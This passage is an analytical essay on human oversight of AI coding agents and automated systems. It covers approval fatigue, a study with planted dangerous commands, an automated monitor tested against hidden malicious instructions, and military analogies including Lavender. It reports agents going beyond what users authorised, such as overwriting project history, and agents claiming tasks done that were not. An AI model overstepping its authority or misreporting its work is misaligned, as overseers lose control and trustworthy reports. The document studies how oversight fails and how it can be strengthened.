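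- *Permission to act*: the agent shows a command or an edit and waits for a yes or no. The user works mainly as a failsafe, checking that this step won't delete or expose something it shouldn't.
- *A question*: the agent asks what the user meant, or which approach they prefer. The user answers as an operator, supplying something the agent lacks.
- *A plan*: in plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves it. The user compares the proposal with what they want, which is mostly an operator's work, and can send it back with changes.

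Users have the same power over permission requests and plans, since both are approval gates, but they do a different job in each case. Users can also set rules in advance that always allow an action, always forbid it or always require a prompt. According to Anthropic, the software around the model enforces these rules, so they apply whatever the model tries to do.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

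Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect failsafe would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were safe. But many users have also tried to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

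Developers describe their own habits in similar terms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Gomes and McPeak, makers of a rival coding tool, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

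Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

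Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without checking them, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Still, the result gives little reason to think that warning people about incidents will make them review actions more closely.

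### One dangerous command

To find out how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked with the agent on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

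The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
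| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person added very little. If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the check allowed, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the check were therefore harder than average for people to spot, perhaps because they looked more like ordinary work. Such a large shortfall would rarely happen by chance if every command was different, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used.

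The result would be much worse if people could overrule the check. If they had approved the same commands as before, only the 137 that both they and the check had blocked would have been stopped. People would probably look harder at a command they knew the check had blocked than at a routine prompt, but the study did not test this.

The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. The decline looks like approval fatigue, possibly combined with the vigilance decrement. If the research lead approved forty replies an hour, she would reach her fiftieth prompt after 75 minutes.

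The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether a few people were reliably careful or everyone was careful occasionally. For the same reason, the decline over a session is a comparison between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Someone who rejected every command would have had a perfect score, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless ones.

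Some of these limits probably made the testers look worse than developers protecting their own work. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

### How good is the automated check?

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose between the two methods, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

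Outside testers have also attacked the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the check, and Apollo held others back for a second test. Across both sets, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against agents using the check. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so it had few successful attacks to prevent.

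The check did less well on a small set of 52 real cases that Anthropic collected, in which an agent working for the company's staff had gone further than the user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

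Users should have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The study with planted commands tested this advantage poorly, since people had little of their own context to draw on. Employees stopped some of the 52 real cases by refusing the action, but others were discovered only afterwards.

Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It wrote in the earlier post that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who examined every action. The experiment suggests that few people do so for long.

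### Why plans meet more resistance

Judging by the 39% and 3% figures, people seem to be better operators than failsafes. They know what they want, so they notice when a plan differs from it, but they may not understand a shell command. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make most of the planning decisions but few of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

There are other explanations. An agent's first plan may need changing far more often than its next command needs stopping. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. The reject button keeps the agent in plan mode and lets the user say what to change, so many of the 39% may have been small revisions rather than discoveries that something was wrong. People see far fewer plans than permission prompts, so they have less chance to tire of them. Users who choose plan mode may also be more inclined to review things.

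The two rejection rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many plans or commands deserved rejection. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to hide a serious flaw in a plan, such as a step that deletes customer records, and count how many people notice it. The study with planted commands ran this kind of test only on permission prompts. Its results are good evidence that people are poor failsafes when they must approve a long series of similar actions, but they don't show that people are good at reviewing plans.

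Even so, a plan seems a better place to ask for someone's attention, because it is in ordinary language and comes before the agent has done any damage, while the user is already thinking about the task. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how often agents ask for help, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Approving a plan can also be the last decision a person makes for some time, because one of the approval options lets the agent carry on with the automated check.

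### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. An Anthropic study of Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

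Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The Decoder is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users give the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often but still let about nine turns in ten pass without interruption.

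People who interrupt an agent are less clearly acting as failsafes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Much of this intervention is an operator's work, because the person is telling the agent what they want. Someone who often steps in for these reasons may still miss a bad command among many harmless ones.

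Anthropic has since made a similar change for most users. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans began in auto mode, in which the automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. The company later extended this default to its other plans. Users can still interrupt, and they can approve an action that the check has blocked. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the program goes back to asking for their approval. In auto mode, a machine does most of the failsafe's routine work and people deal with the cases it cannot settle, much as Bainbridge described.

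Users can still set limits before the agent starts, as Baum and colleagues recommend for the research lead. If a user types "don't publish anything until I've looked at it", the check treats this as a reason to block publication, but it may lose the instruction if the program shortens a long conversation. Users can avoid this problem by adding a rule in the settings that forbids publication.

However, people may not use such limits well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote their own policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. When people could set a rule, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and people then approved most of the actions that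 went too far. The policies may have done worse because people put off deciding, rather than because deciding in advance is a bad idea.

### Right number, wrong method

Permission prompts are meant to catch dangerous actions, but an agent can also fail through a series of safe ones. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe several examples from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way other scientists would accept.

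In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

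Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The researcher could check the data quickly with a simple graph, because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent carelessly moves data between them, every label can shift by one frame of video. The program would still run without errors and the legs would still alternate on the graph, so this check would not reveal the mistake.

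In both cases, noticing the failure required the kind of knowledge an operator has. A failsafe who knew only that the agent should not delete files or leak data would have had no reason to object. This supports the view that separating the two jobs has a drawback, at least where failures look like normal work.

Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight:

- *Knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
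- *Observation* of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as the final output.
- *Control* over how it works, such as limits on the tools and data it may use.
- *Intervention* in time to correct a failure.

Intervention depends on the other three, and they argue that developers too often supply a pause button without giving overseers the knowledge or the view they need to decide when to press it. The list overlaps with the four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, but it leaves out self-control and the overseer's intentions. The experiment with planted commands suggests that these belong on it too, because most testers approved the dangerous command even though they could see it and could have rejected it.

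The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell the agent before it started. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, and it sometimes chose badly. A long prompt described the steps and supplied helpful code, but one team member worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, while the long prompt cost more to run. Outside a test, it's fine for the user to supply part of the solution, but a scientist who has to specify every detail has done much of the work the agent was meant to take over.

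The fieldwork shows what good checking can require, but not how often people do it. These scientists were looking for faults because their project was to evaluate agents. A researcher with a plausible answer and a deadline might not check the agent's steps at all. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and employers to give overseers the time to inspect it and the authority to act on what they find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also discuss the limits of better explanations.

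### Whether the task is right

A permission prompt rarely gives anyone a reason to consider whether the task itself is right. Suppose a manager asks a coding agent for a program that records how long each employee spends away from the keyboard. The agent asks to create a file, install some software and run a test. The manager can approve all three as harmless without considering whether it is fair to monitor people this way. The agent's plan offers a better opportunity to consider fairness because it describes the whole program, but the manager still has to raise the question unprompted.

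The automated check does not fill this gap. It mainly tests whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and a sufficiently specific instruction can clear many of its blocks. Anthropic applied the same logic when it compared flagged sessions, grading how explicitly the user had requested each harmful action to separate requested harm from unrequested harm. That is the right way to assess a failsafe, but a moral arbiter would be at least as interested in the harm that somebody requested.

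The limits developers set for themselves also tend to protect their own data and systems. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. These precautions are sensible, and some also protect customers and colleagues, but refusing an agent access to a file is different from deciding that it should not do a job.

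*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes work closer to the moral arbiter's job. Eight university tutors spent three months overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The assistant was a chatbot rather than an agent, but it answered students without prior approval. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

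The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them, share them with each other, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to change the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

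Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing unusual ones gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before. They still doubted that their comments mattered, probably because the assistant's instructions had changed only once. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it is weak evidence of how common these reactions are. It also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

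A better interface could not settle what the assistant ought to do. One tutor said giving feedback felt like offering an opinion. The same tutor had noticed a problem in one conversation and then seen the opposite as a problem in another. A second tutor wanted more guidance so that all the tutors would judge alike, and a third expected a clear goal to make the results fairer. Faas and colleagues argue that the tutors lacked a norm rather than information. An interface can show overseers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone with authority still has to set the standard. Otherwise, each overseer decides what the standard is for the conversations they happen to read.

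Part of this disagreement was about teaching methods, and deciding what a system should do is the operator's job. But how much help each student gets is also a question of fairness, and the students had no say in it. The research lead would face the same difficulty if she asked an assistant to review her agent's letters. He could easily spot a wrong attachment, but he could not judge whether the agent was too hard on students who missed a deadline until somebody had decided what those students were owed.

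## How speed and opacity affect each job

An overseer may know exactly what standard to apply but have no time to apply it because the agent acts too fast. Such an agent may keep clear records that nobody has time to read. Opacity, the degree to which an overseer cannot tell what a system is doing or why, is a separate problem, because even a slow agent may be impossible to understand.

### Harm before a halt

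Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on how destructive it is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A rough version for an agent needs only two numbers:

*harmful actions before a halt = actions per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and stop*

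Suppose a university gives its staff an agent that takes two actions a minute, faster than the research lead's. One staff member's agent starts attaching participants' raw data to everything it sends. The user needs 90 seconds to notice, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to stop it. In those 130 seconds, the agent sends about four messages (2 × 130 ÷ 60 = 4.3).

Now suppose 100 agents run the same software and develop the same fault at once. If an administrator stops them all with one command after 130 seconds, they will have sent about 430 messages. If the administrator has to stop them one by one, at ten seconds each, they will send about 2,080. Human secretaries make mistakes too, but a hundred of them are unlikely to make the same one at the same time. Because a flaw in one weapon is probably present in the rest, Scharre wants militaries to consider the combined damage that all weapons of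 the same type could do.

The calculation assumes that every action is harmful once the fault appears. If only one in ten were harmful, the 100 agents would send 43 harmful messages in 130 seconds, but people would probably take longer to notice the fault. The total also doesn't measure severity, and one deleted database can matter more than hundreds of misdirected letters.

Scharre's example of harm at high speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the first official report, an automated order completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to each other. Later research pointed to a mixture of causes. People supervised the market in principle, but Scharre compares them to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway.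 Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading halts, which were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. He points out that nobody has the authority to impose such a halt in a war.

### How much one person can check

An approval gate avoids this delay because nothing happens until a person agrees, but each review takes time. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day without breaks. The 100 agents take 96,000 actions in that time, so one person can check 1% of them. Checking them all would take 100 people, one per agent, which would probably cancel out the labour the agents save.

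The university could instead let the agents act freely and have someone check a random sample of their actions. A person who checks one action in a hundred will see, on average, one in a hundred of the harmful ones. That may be enough to catch a common fault, such as a brusque tone, but not a rare and serious one.

Suppose 96 of the day's 96,000 actions are dangerous. A random sample of 960 has a 62% chance of including at least one. The reviewer also has to recognise it, and if people recognised only 14% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's study with planted commands, the chance of catching at least one that day would fall to about 13%. Reviewing the riskiest actions first would work better if software can identify them.

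Another option is to slow the agents down. Shooting down a missile requires speed, but Scharre doubts that the need for speed justifies autonomous weapons aimed at people, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to approve each shot. Similarly, a student who asks for an extension can usually wait an hour for the answer.

Slowing down is less attractive when people are waiting for the agent. If an agent finishes an hour's work in a minute, a ten-minute wait for the research lead to answer a question makes up most of the total time, and she may be tempted to tell it to guess. As an operator, she can often avoid the wait by giving the agent information earlier, such as telling it about her co-authors' phone call as soon as the call ends. This is harder for a moral arbiter, because the harm to a particular person may become apparent only when the case arises.

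### What an overseer can learn from actions alone

A failsafe can often work without knowing an agent's reasons, because a wrong attachment, a deleted folder or a payment to an unknown account is visible in what the agent does. But the failsafe needs an accurate record of those actions. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed they had not completed. The record should therefore come from the software around the agent rather than from the agent.

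Actions reveal less when the harm depends on what comes next. An agent that copies a file to a new folder may be making a backup or preparing to send the file to a stranger. A failsafe who could see the purpose might stop the agent as it copies the file. One who sees only actions has to either wait until the agent tries to send the file or forbid all copying, which would also block a lot of useful work.

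Opacity also makes it hard to know where to look for failures. Scharre notes that a complex system may behave predictably most of the time without its users knowing when it will fail. In one experiment, image-recognition systems identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A person would not make that mistake and so might not think to check for it.

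The moral arbiter mostly needs information about the world. To decide whether the journalist should get a reply, the research lead needs to know what publicity would do to the student's thesis and whether the reply could wait. Information about the model's internals can't replace these facts. But sometimes an act is right or wrong because of the reason for it. An agent might send identical rejection letters to an applicant who lacks a required qualification and to one it has marked down for being old. Comparing hundreds of decisions could reveal that older applicants do worse, but judging a particular rejection fairly requires knowing the reason for it.

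Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) raises the question of whether control is meaningful if a person approves a target chosen by a neural network whose reasoning they cannot understand. The answer depends on what else the person knows. Someone who can see a tank with no civilians nearby can check the target and judge the attack without understanding the network. But if the network's score is the only evidence that a man is a fighter, the person has almost nothing to check or weigh.

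Opacity probably affects the operator least, because an agent can ask for what it needs. Opacity still causes trouble if the agent makes an assumption without mentioning it. For example, if the agent assumes the co-authors want secrecy and drafts a vague reply, the research lead may never realise she should have told it about the call.

The company that supplies an agent may not understand it much better than its users do. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems are expected to help users interpret outputs and detect failures. But many suppliers build on another company's model, and the Act does not require that company to disclose enough detail for the supplier to do this well.

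### What written reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, may not include everything that influenced the model, but a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble.

If the agent writes in its chain of thought that a stranger asked for the copied file, the failsafe could read this and stop the agent before anything leaves the university. But if the agent works out its next step without writing it down, the failsafe can judge it only by its actions.

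A moral arbiter might learn from the same text that age counted against a rejected applicant. If the text didn't mention age, that would prove little, because age could have influenced the agent without appearing in what it wrote.

Overseers also use evidence about a model before and after it acts. *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how oversight could weaken as models improve. The institute, which introduces the report in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, interviewed 25 experts for it. The report covers audits before a model's release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. An investigator has more time than a failsafe, but time does not help much if the model left no record of why it acted.

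### Which job will machines take first?

Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's job first. That could give people more time to act as failsafe and moral arbiter, but he warns that the time pressure behind the automation may leave them less time for both.

Automation gives human overseers more time to act as failsafe and moral arbiter only if nobody uses the time saved to do more at once. Suppose a crew used to spend 30 seconds steering one bomb to its target. If the bomb steers itself, the crew can spend those 30 seconds watching for a church. But if the air force then has the crew release ten bombs at once, it has only three seconds for each.

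Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct people in much of land and naval warfare, because in 2023 AI was advancing faster than robotics. Software could identify and rank targets, while robots still struggled to cross mud, clear a building or load ammunition. The paper replaces Scharre's centaur, whose human head and animal body represent people directing machines, with a minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body. Software already directed workers in Amazon's warehouses. It stored goods wherever they could be collected fastest and told workers what to fetch, and the workers could not have found anything without it.

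On this forecast, the operator's job survives in a reduced form. The warehouse could not ship parcels without its workers, but it relies on them more for manual work than for judgement. The other two jobs are weakened more. Sparrow and Henschke argue that once a system is usually right, soldiers who overrule it will put themselves and their comrades at risk, so they will gradually come to treat its advice as orders. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its crew is unlikely to contradict it.

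The argument would weaken if robots stopped lagging behind software. Sparrow and Henschke also accept that the answer depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad that takes orders from software may belong to a company under a human officer, who can still judge whether the mission is justified.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect that as military systems become more autonomous, people will make fewer decisions at the moment of action and more when they design the systems and write the rules. They also warn that software can narrow a decision before a person sees it by presenting a short list of options. They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation crosses set thresholds. Their essay offers a framework without evidence that it works, but in rocket launches one of the three jobs has already shifted from the moment of action to design and rule-writing.

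### From safety officers to automatic destruct systems

For decades, a safety officer at American launch sites watched each rocket's path and could send a radio command to destroy it if it headed towards people. The officer worked almost purely as a failsafe. Many rockets now carry an automatic system instead. Its computers track the rocket with satellite navigation and other sensors, and destroy the rocket if its path crosses limits that people set before launch. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017.

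Three months later, a launch in New Zealand showed one weakness of the older arrangement. Safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after about four minutes, although the rocket was flying normally. A contractor had misconfigured ground equipment, so the officials lost their data, and their rules required them to stop the flight. A system on board would not have needed that link to the ground.

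Automatic systems can fail too. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight in April 2023, its automatic destruct system fired, but the vehicle kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

Rockets suit an automatic failsafe unusually well because engineers can describe a dangerous path in numbers, and destroying an uncrewed rocket early in its flight is usually much safer than letting it reach a town. Some agent failures could be handled the same way. For example, software could suspend any agent that sends large attachments to several new addresses within a minute. If it detected the fault and stopped all 100 of the university's agents within a second, they would send about three harmful messages instead of 430. But a limit like this would not detect that a polite letter misstates what the co-authors agreed to, though another AI model might if it had the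 right information.

People still choose the limits, and in doing so they make moral judgements in advance. American rules for commercial launches, for example, cap expected public casualties at one per 10,000 launches, a risk that regulators, rather than the rocket's computer, judged acceptable.

### Deciding before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, which they call anticipatory oversight. Instead of approving individual messages, the research lead would write what they call a "normative agenda" for her Secretary Agent. It would have four kinds of content, which might look like this:

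- *Purposes*: answer routine messages, and protect time for supervising students.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: never send participants' raw data, and never accept a speaking invitation without asking.
- *Considerations*: give weight to her duties as a mentor and to the confidentiality she owes collaborators, especially where no rule settles the matter.
- *Escalation triggers*: hand the message back to her if the agent is unsure, if the stakes are high or if it has started turning down one group unusually often.

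The overseer does part of each job in advance. She acts as an operator when she explains what she wants, as a failsafe when she sets boundaries and triggers, and as a moral arbiter when she decides what the agent owes to other people. Software then has to hold the agent to this agenda. Training can make the agent responsive to her reasons, while outside controls, such as limits on which tools it can use, apply no matter what it tries to do.

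After the agent has run for a while, the research lead inspects what it did and revises the agenda. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent declines several meetings over a week. Each refusal makes sense, because the time is taken or the topic is minor, but most go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research lead would probably have approved each refusal individually. But when she sees them together, she realises that the agent is neglecting her students, and perhaps that she never told it how much they mattered.

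Reviewing decisions afterward has an advantage over an approval gate, because a moral arbiter who looks at a week's decisions together may notice an unfairness that is invisible in any single case. But the review comes too late for students already turned away, and it cannot recover a confidential manuscript that has already been shared.

The method also requires software that lets her express reasons as well as fixed rules, compare the agent's record with those reasons, and change the agenda quickly. The record will be harder to interpret if the model writes down little of its reasoning. She could still see from the calendar that students were losing out, but she might not be able to tell why the agent had ranked a journalist above them. Baum and colleagues accept that current systems may not meet their requirements, and say that in that case people should postpone high-risk uses rather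 than relax the requirements.

They also argue for "strict moral answerability", which means the research lead must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. A student who lost supervision could demand an explanation, and the research lead would have to justify the agenda, offer an excuse or apologise. She would deserve blame only if she had no adequate justification or excuse. This gives the student someone to turn to, though an explanation may be little comfort if nobody foresaw or controlled what happened.

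Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could become a ritual that gives only an illusion of control. The work also takes sustained attention, which the research lead may not have. Yan's experiment offers some evidence that people do this work badly, since those who could write policies in advance mostly put off the decision. These problems don't refute the proposal, but they suggest that people will need more than a blank page headed "your values".

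### When conditions change after planning

A sound plan can also go out of date. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini raised this objection to a Dutch government view that commanders could exercise enough control over a weapon when planning an attack. They accept that this may work for targets commanders know about beforehand. But Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack without further approval. In that time, the enemy might move a mobile radar next to a school.

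The research lead faces the same problem. On Monday she tells her agent it may discuss the study with journalists. On Wednesday a co-author phones to say he has found a serious error in the data. An escalation trigger helps only if the agent learns that something has changed and recognises that it matters, and this agent does not know about the call. Frequent inspections would shorten the time it spends following an outdated agenda, but they would not protect a journalist who writes five minutes after the call.

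Amoroso and Tamburrini propose matching the level of human control to the situation. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI agent managing an inbox.

| Level | Weapon | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The research lead writes and sends the reply |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | The agent offers several replies and she picks one |
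| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | The agent's draft waits until she presses "send" |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can abort | The reply goes out after ten minutes unless she cancels it |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | The agent replies at its own discretion, under her agenda |

For weapons, the proposal makes levels 1 and 2 the default and allows level 4 as an exception for defences against rockets and shells. Any other exception would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 could be enough for a target that people had chosen during planning, because the person approving the attack would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. The ability to learn, circle for hours or act in a swarm would count in favour of more control. The proposal would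 rule out level 5 unless the time and area were so limited that people had in effect chosen the target.

Britain's Brimstone missile shows why the setting matters. An early version searched for targets by itself within an area its user had marked out. This did not comply with the rules for using force in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

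The research lead could choose a level for each kind of message. Meeting confirmations could go out at level 5 and routine replies at level 4, while confidential files waited for approval at level 3. She might personally write to a student who had failed an exam. If only two of the forty replies an hour needed her approval, she could spend several minutes on each of those two. But something has to sort the messages first, and it may mistake a polite question from a journalist for a routine message.

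Levels 1 to 3 also limit a system to the speed of human decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this an advantage in war, because it reduces the danger of autonomous weapons reacting to each other before anyone can intervene. A military that expects a faster enemy may disagree, but Scharre thinks it could often keep a person in the loop with little delay, since the person would only have to authorise targets, not steer the weapon.

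### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli army system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The army adopted its lists after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and having "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

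The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful and that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It is uncertain how people used the system, because the officers were anonymous and the army has not published records that would settle the matter.

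If the officers' account is accurate, one person spending 20 seconds on each name and working eight hours a day could have approved all 37,000 in 26 days. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of those names would have been wrong. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. The approver was therefore a very limited failsafe. Twenty seconds also left no real opportunity to act as a moral arbiter, and anyone who accepts the dignity argument will find this check a shocking way to decide whether someone should die.

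Other people had made moral decisions earlier. According to the officers, in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army denied setting such limits by category. If the limits existed, they were a grim example of judgement in advance, in which one decision about how many civilian deaths to accept applied to many strikes. Setting limits beforehand saves time whether or not they are humane, and an error in them affects every case they cover.

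The time pressure also differed from that on a C-RAM crew, which has seconds before a mortar round lands. The officers said that many of the strikes hit men at home with their families, and that commanders kept demanding more targets. If so, much of the hurry was the army's choice. A hundred analysts, spending an hour on each name, could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 46 working days.

Even an hour would not help an analyst who could see only Lavender's rating. The analyst would also need the underlying intelligence, information about who else was in the building, and the authority to refuse. The army says its analysts do carry out independent checks, but analysts could use the same database either to review names carefully or to approve them without scrutiny. Records of how long they spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how often they refused would help to show which they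 did.
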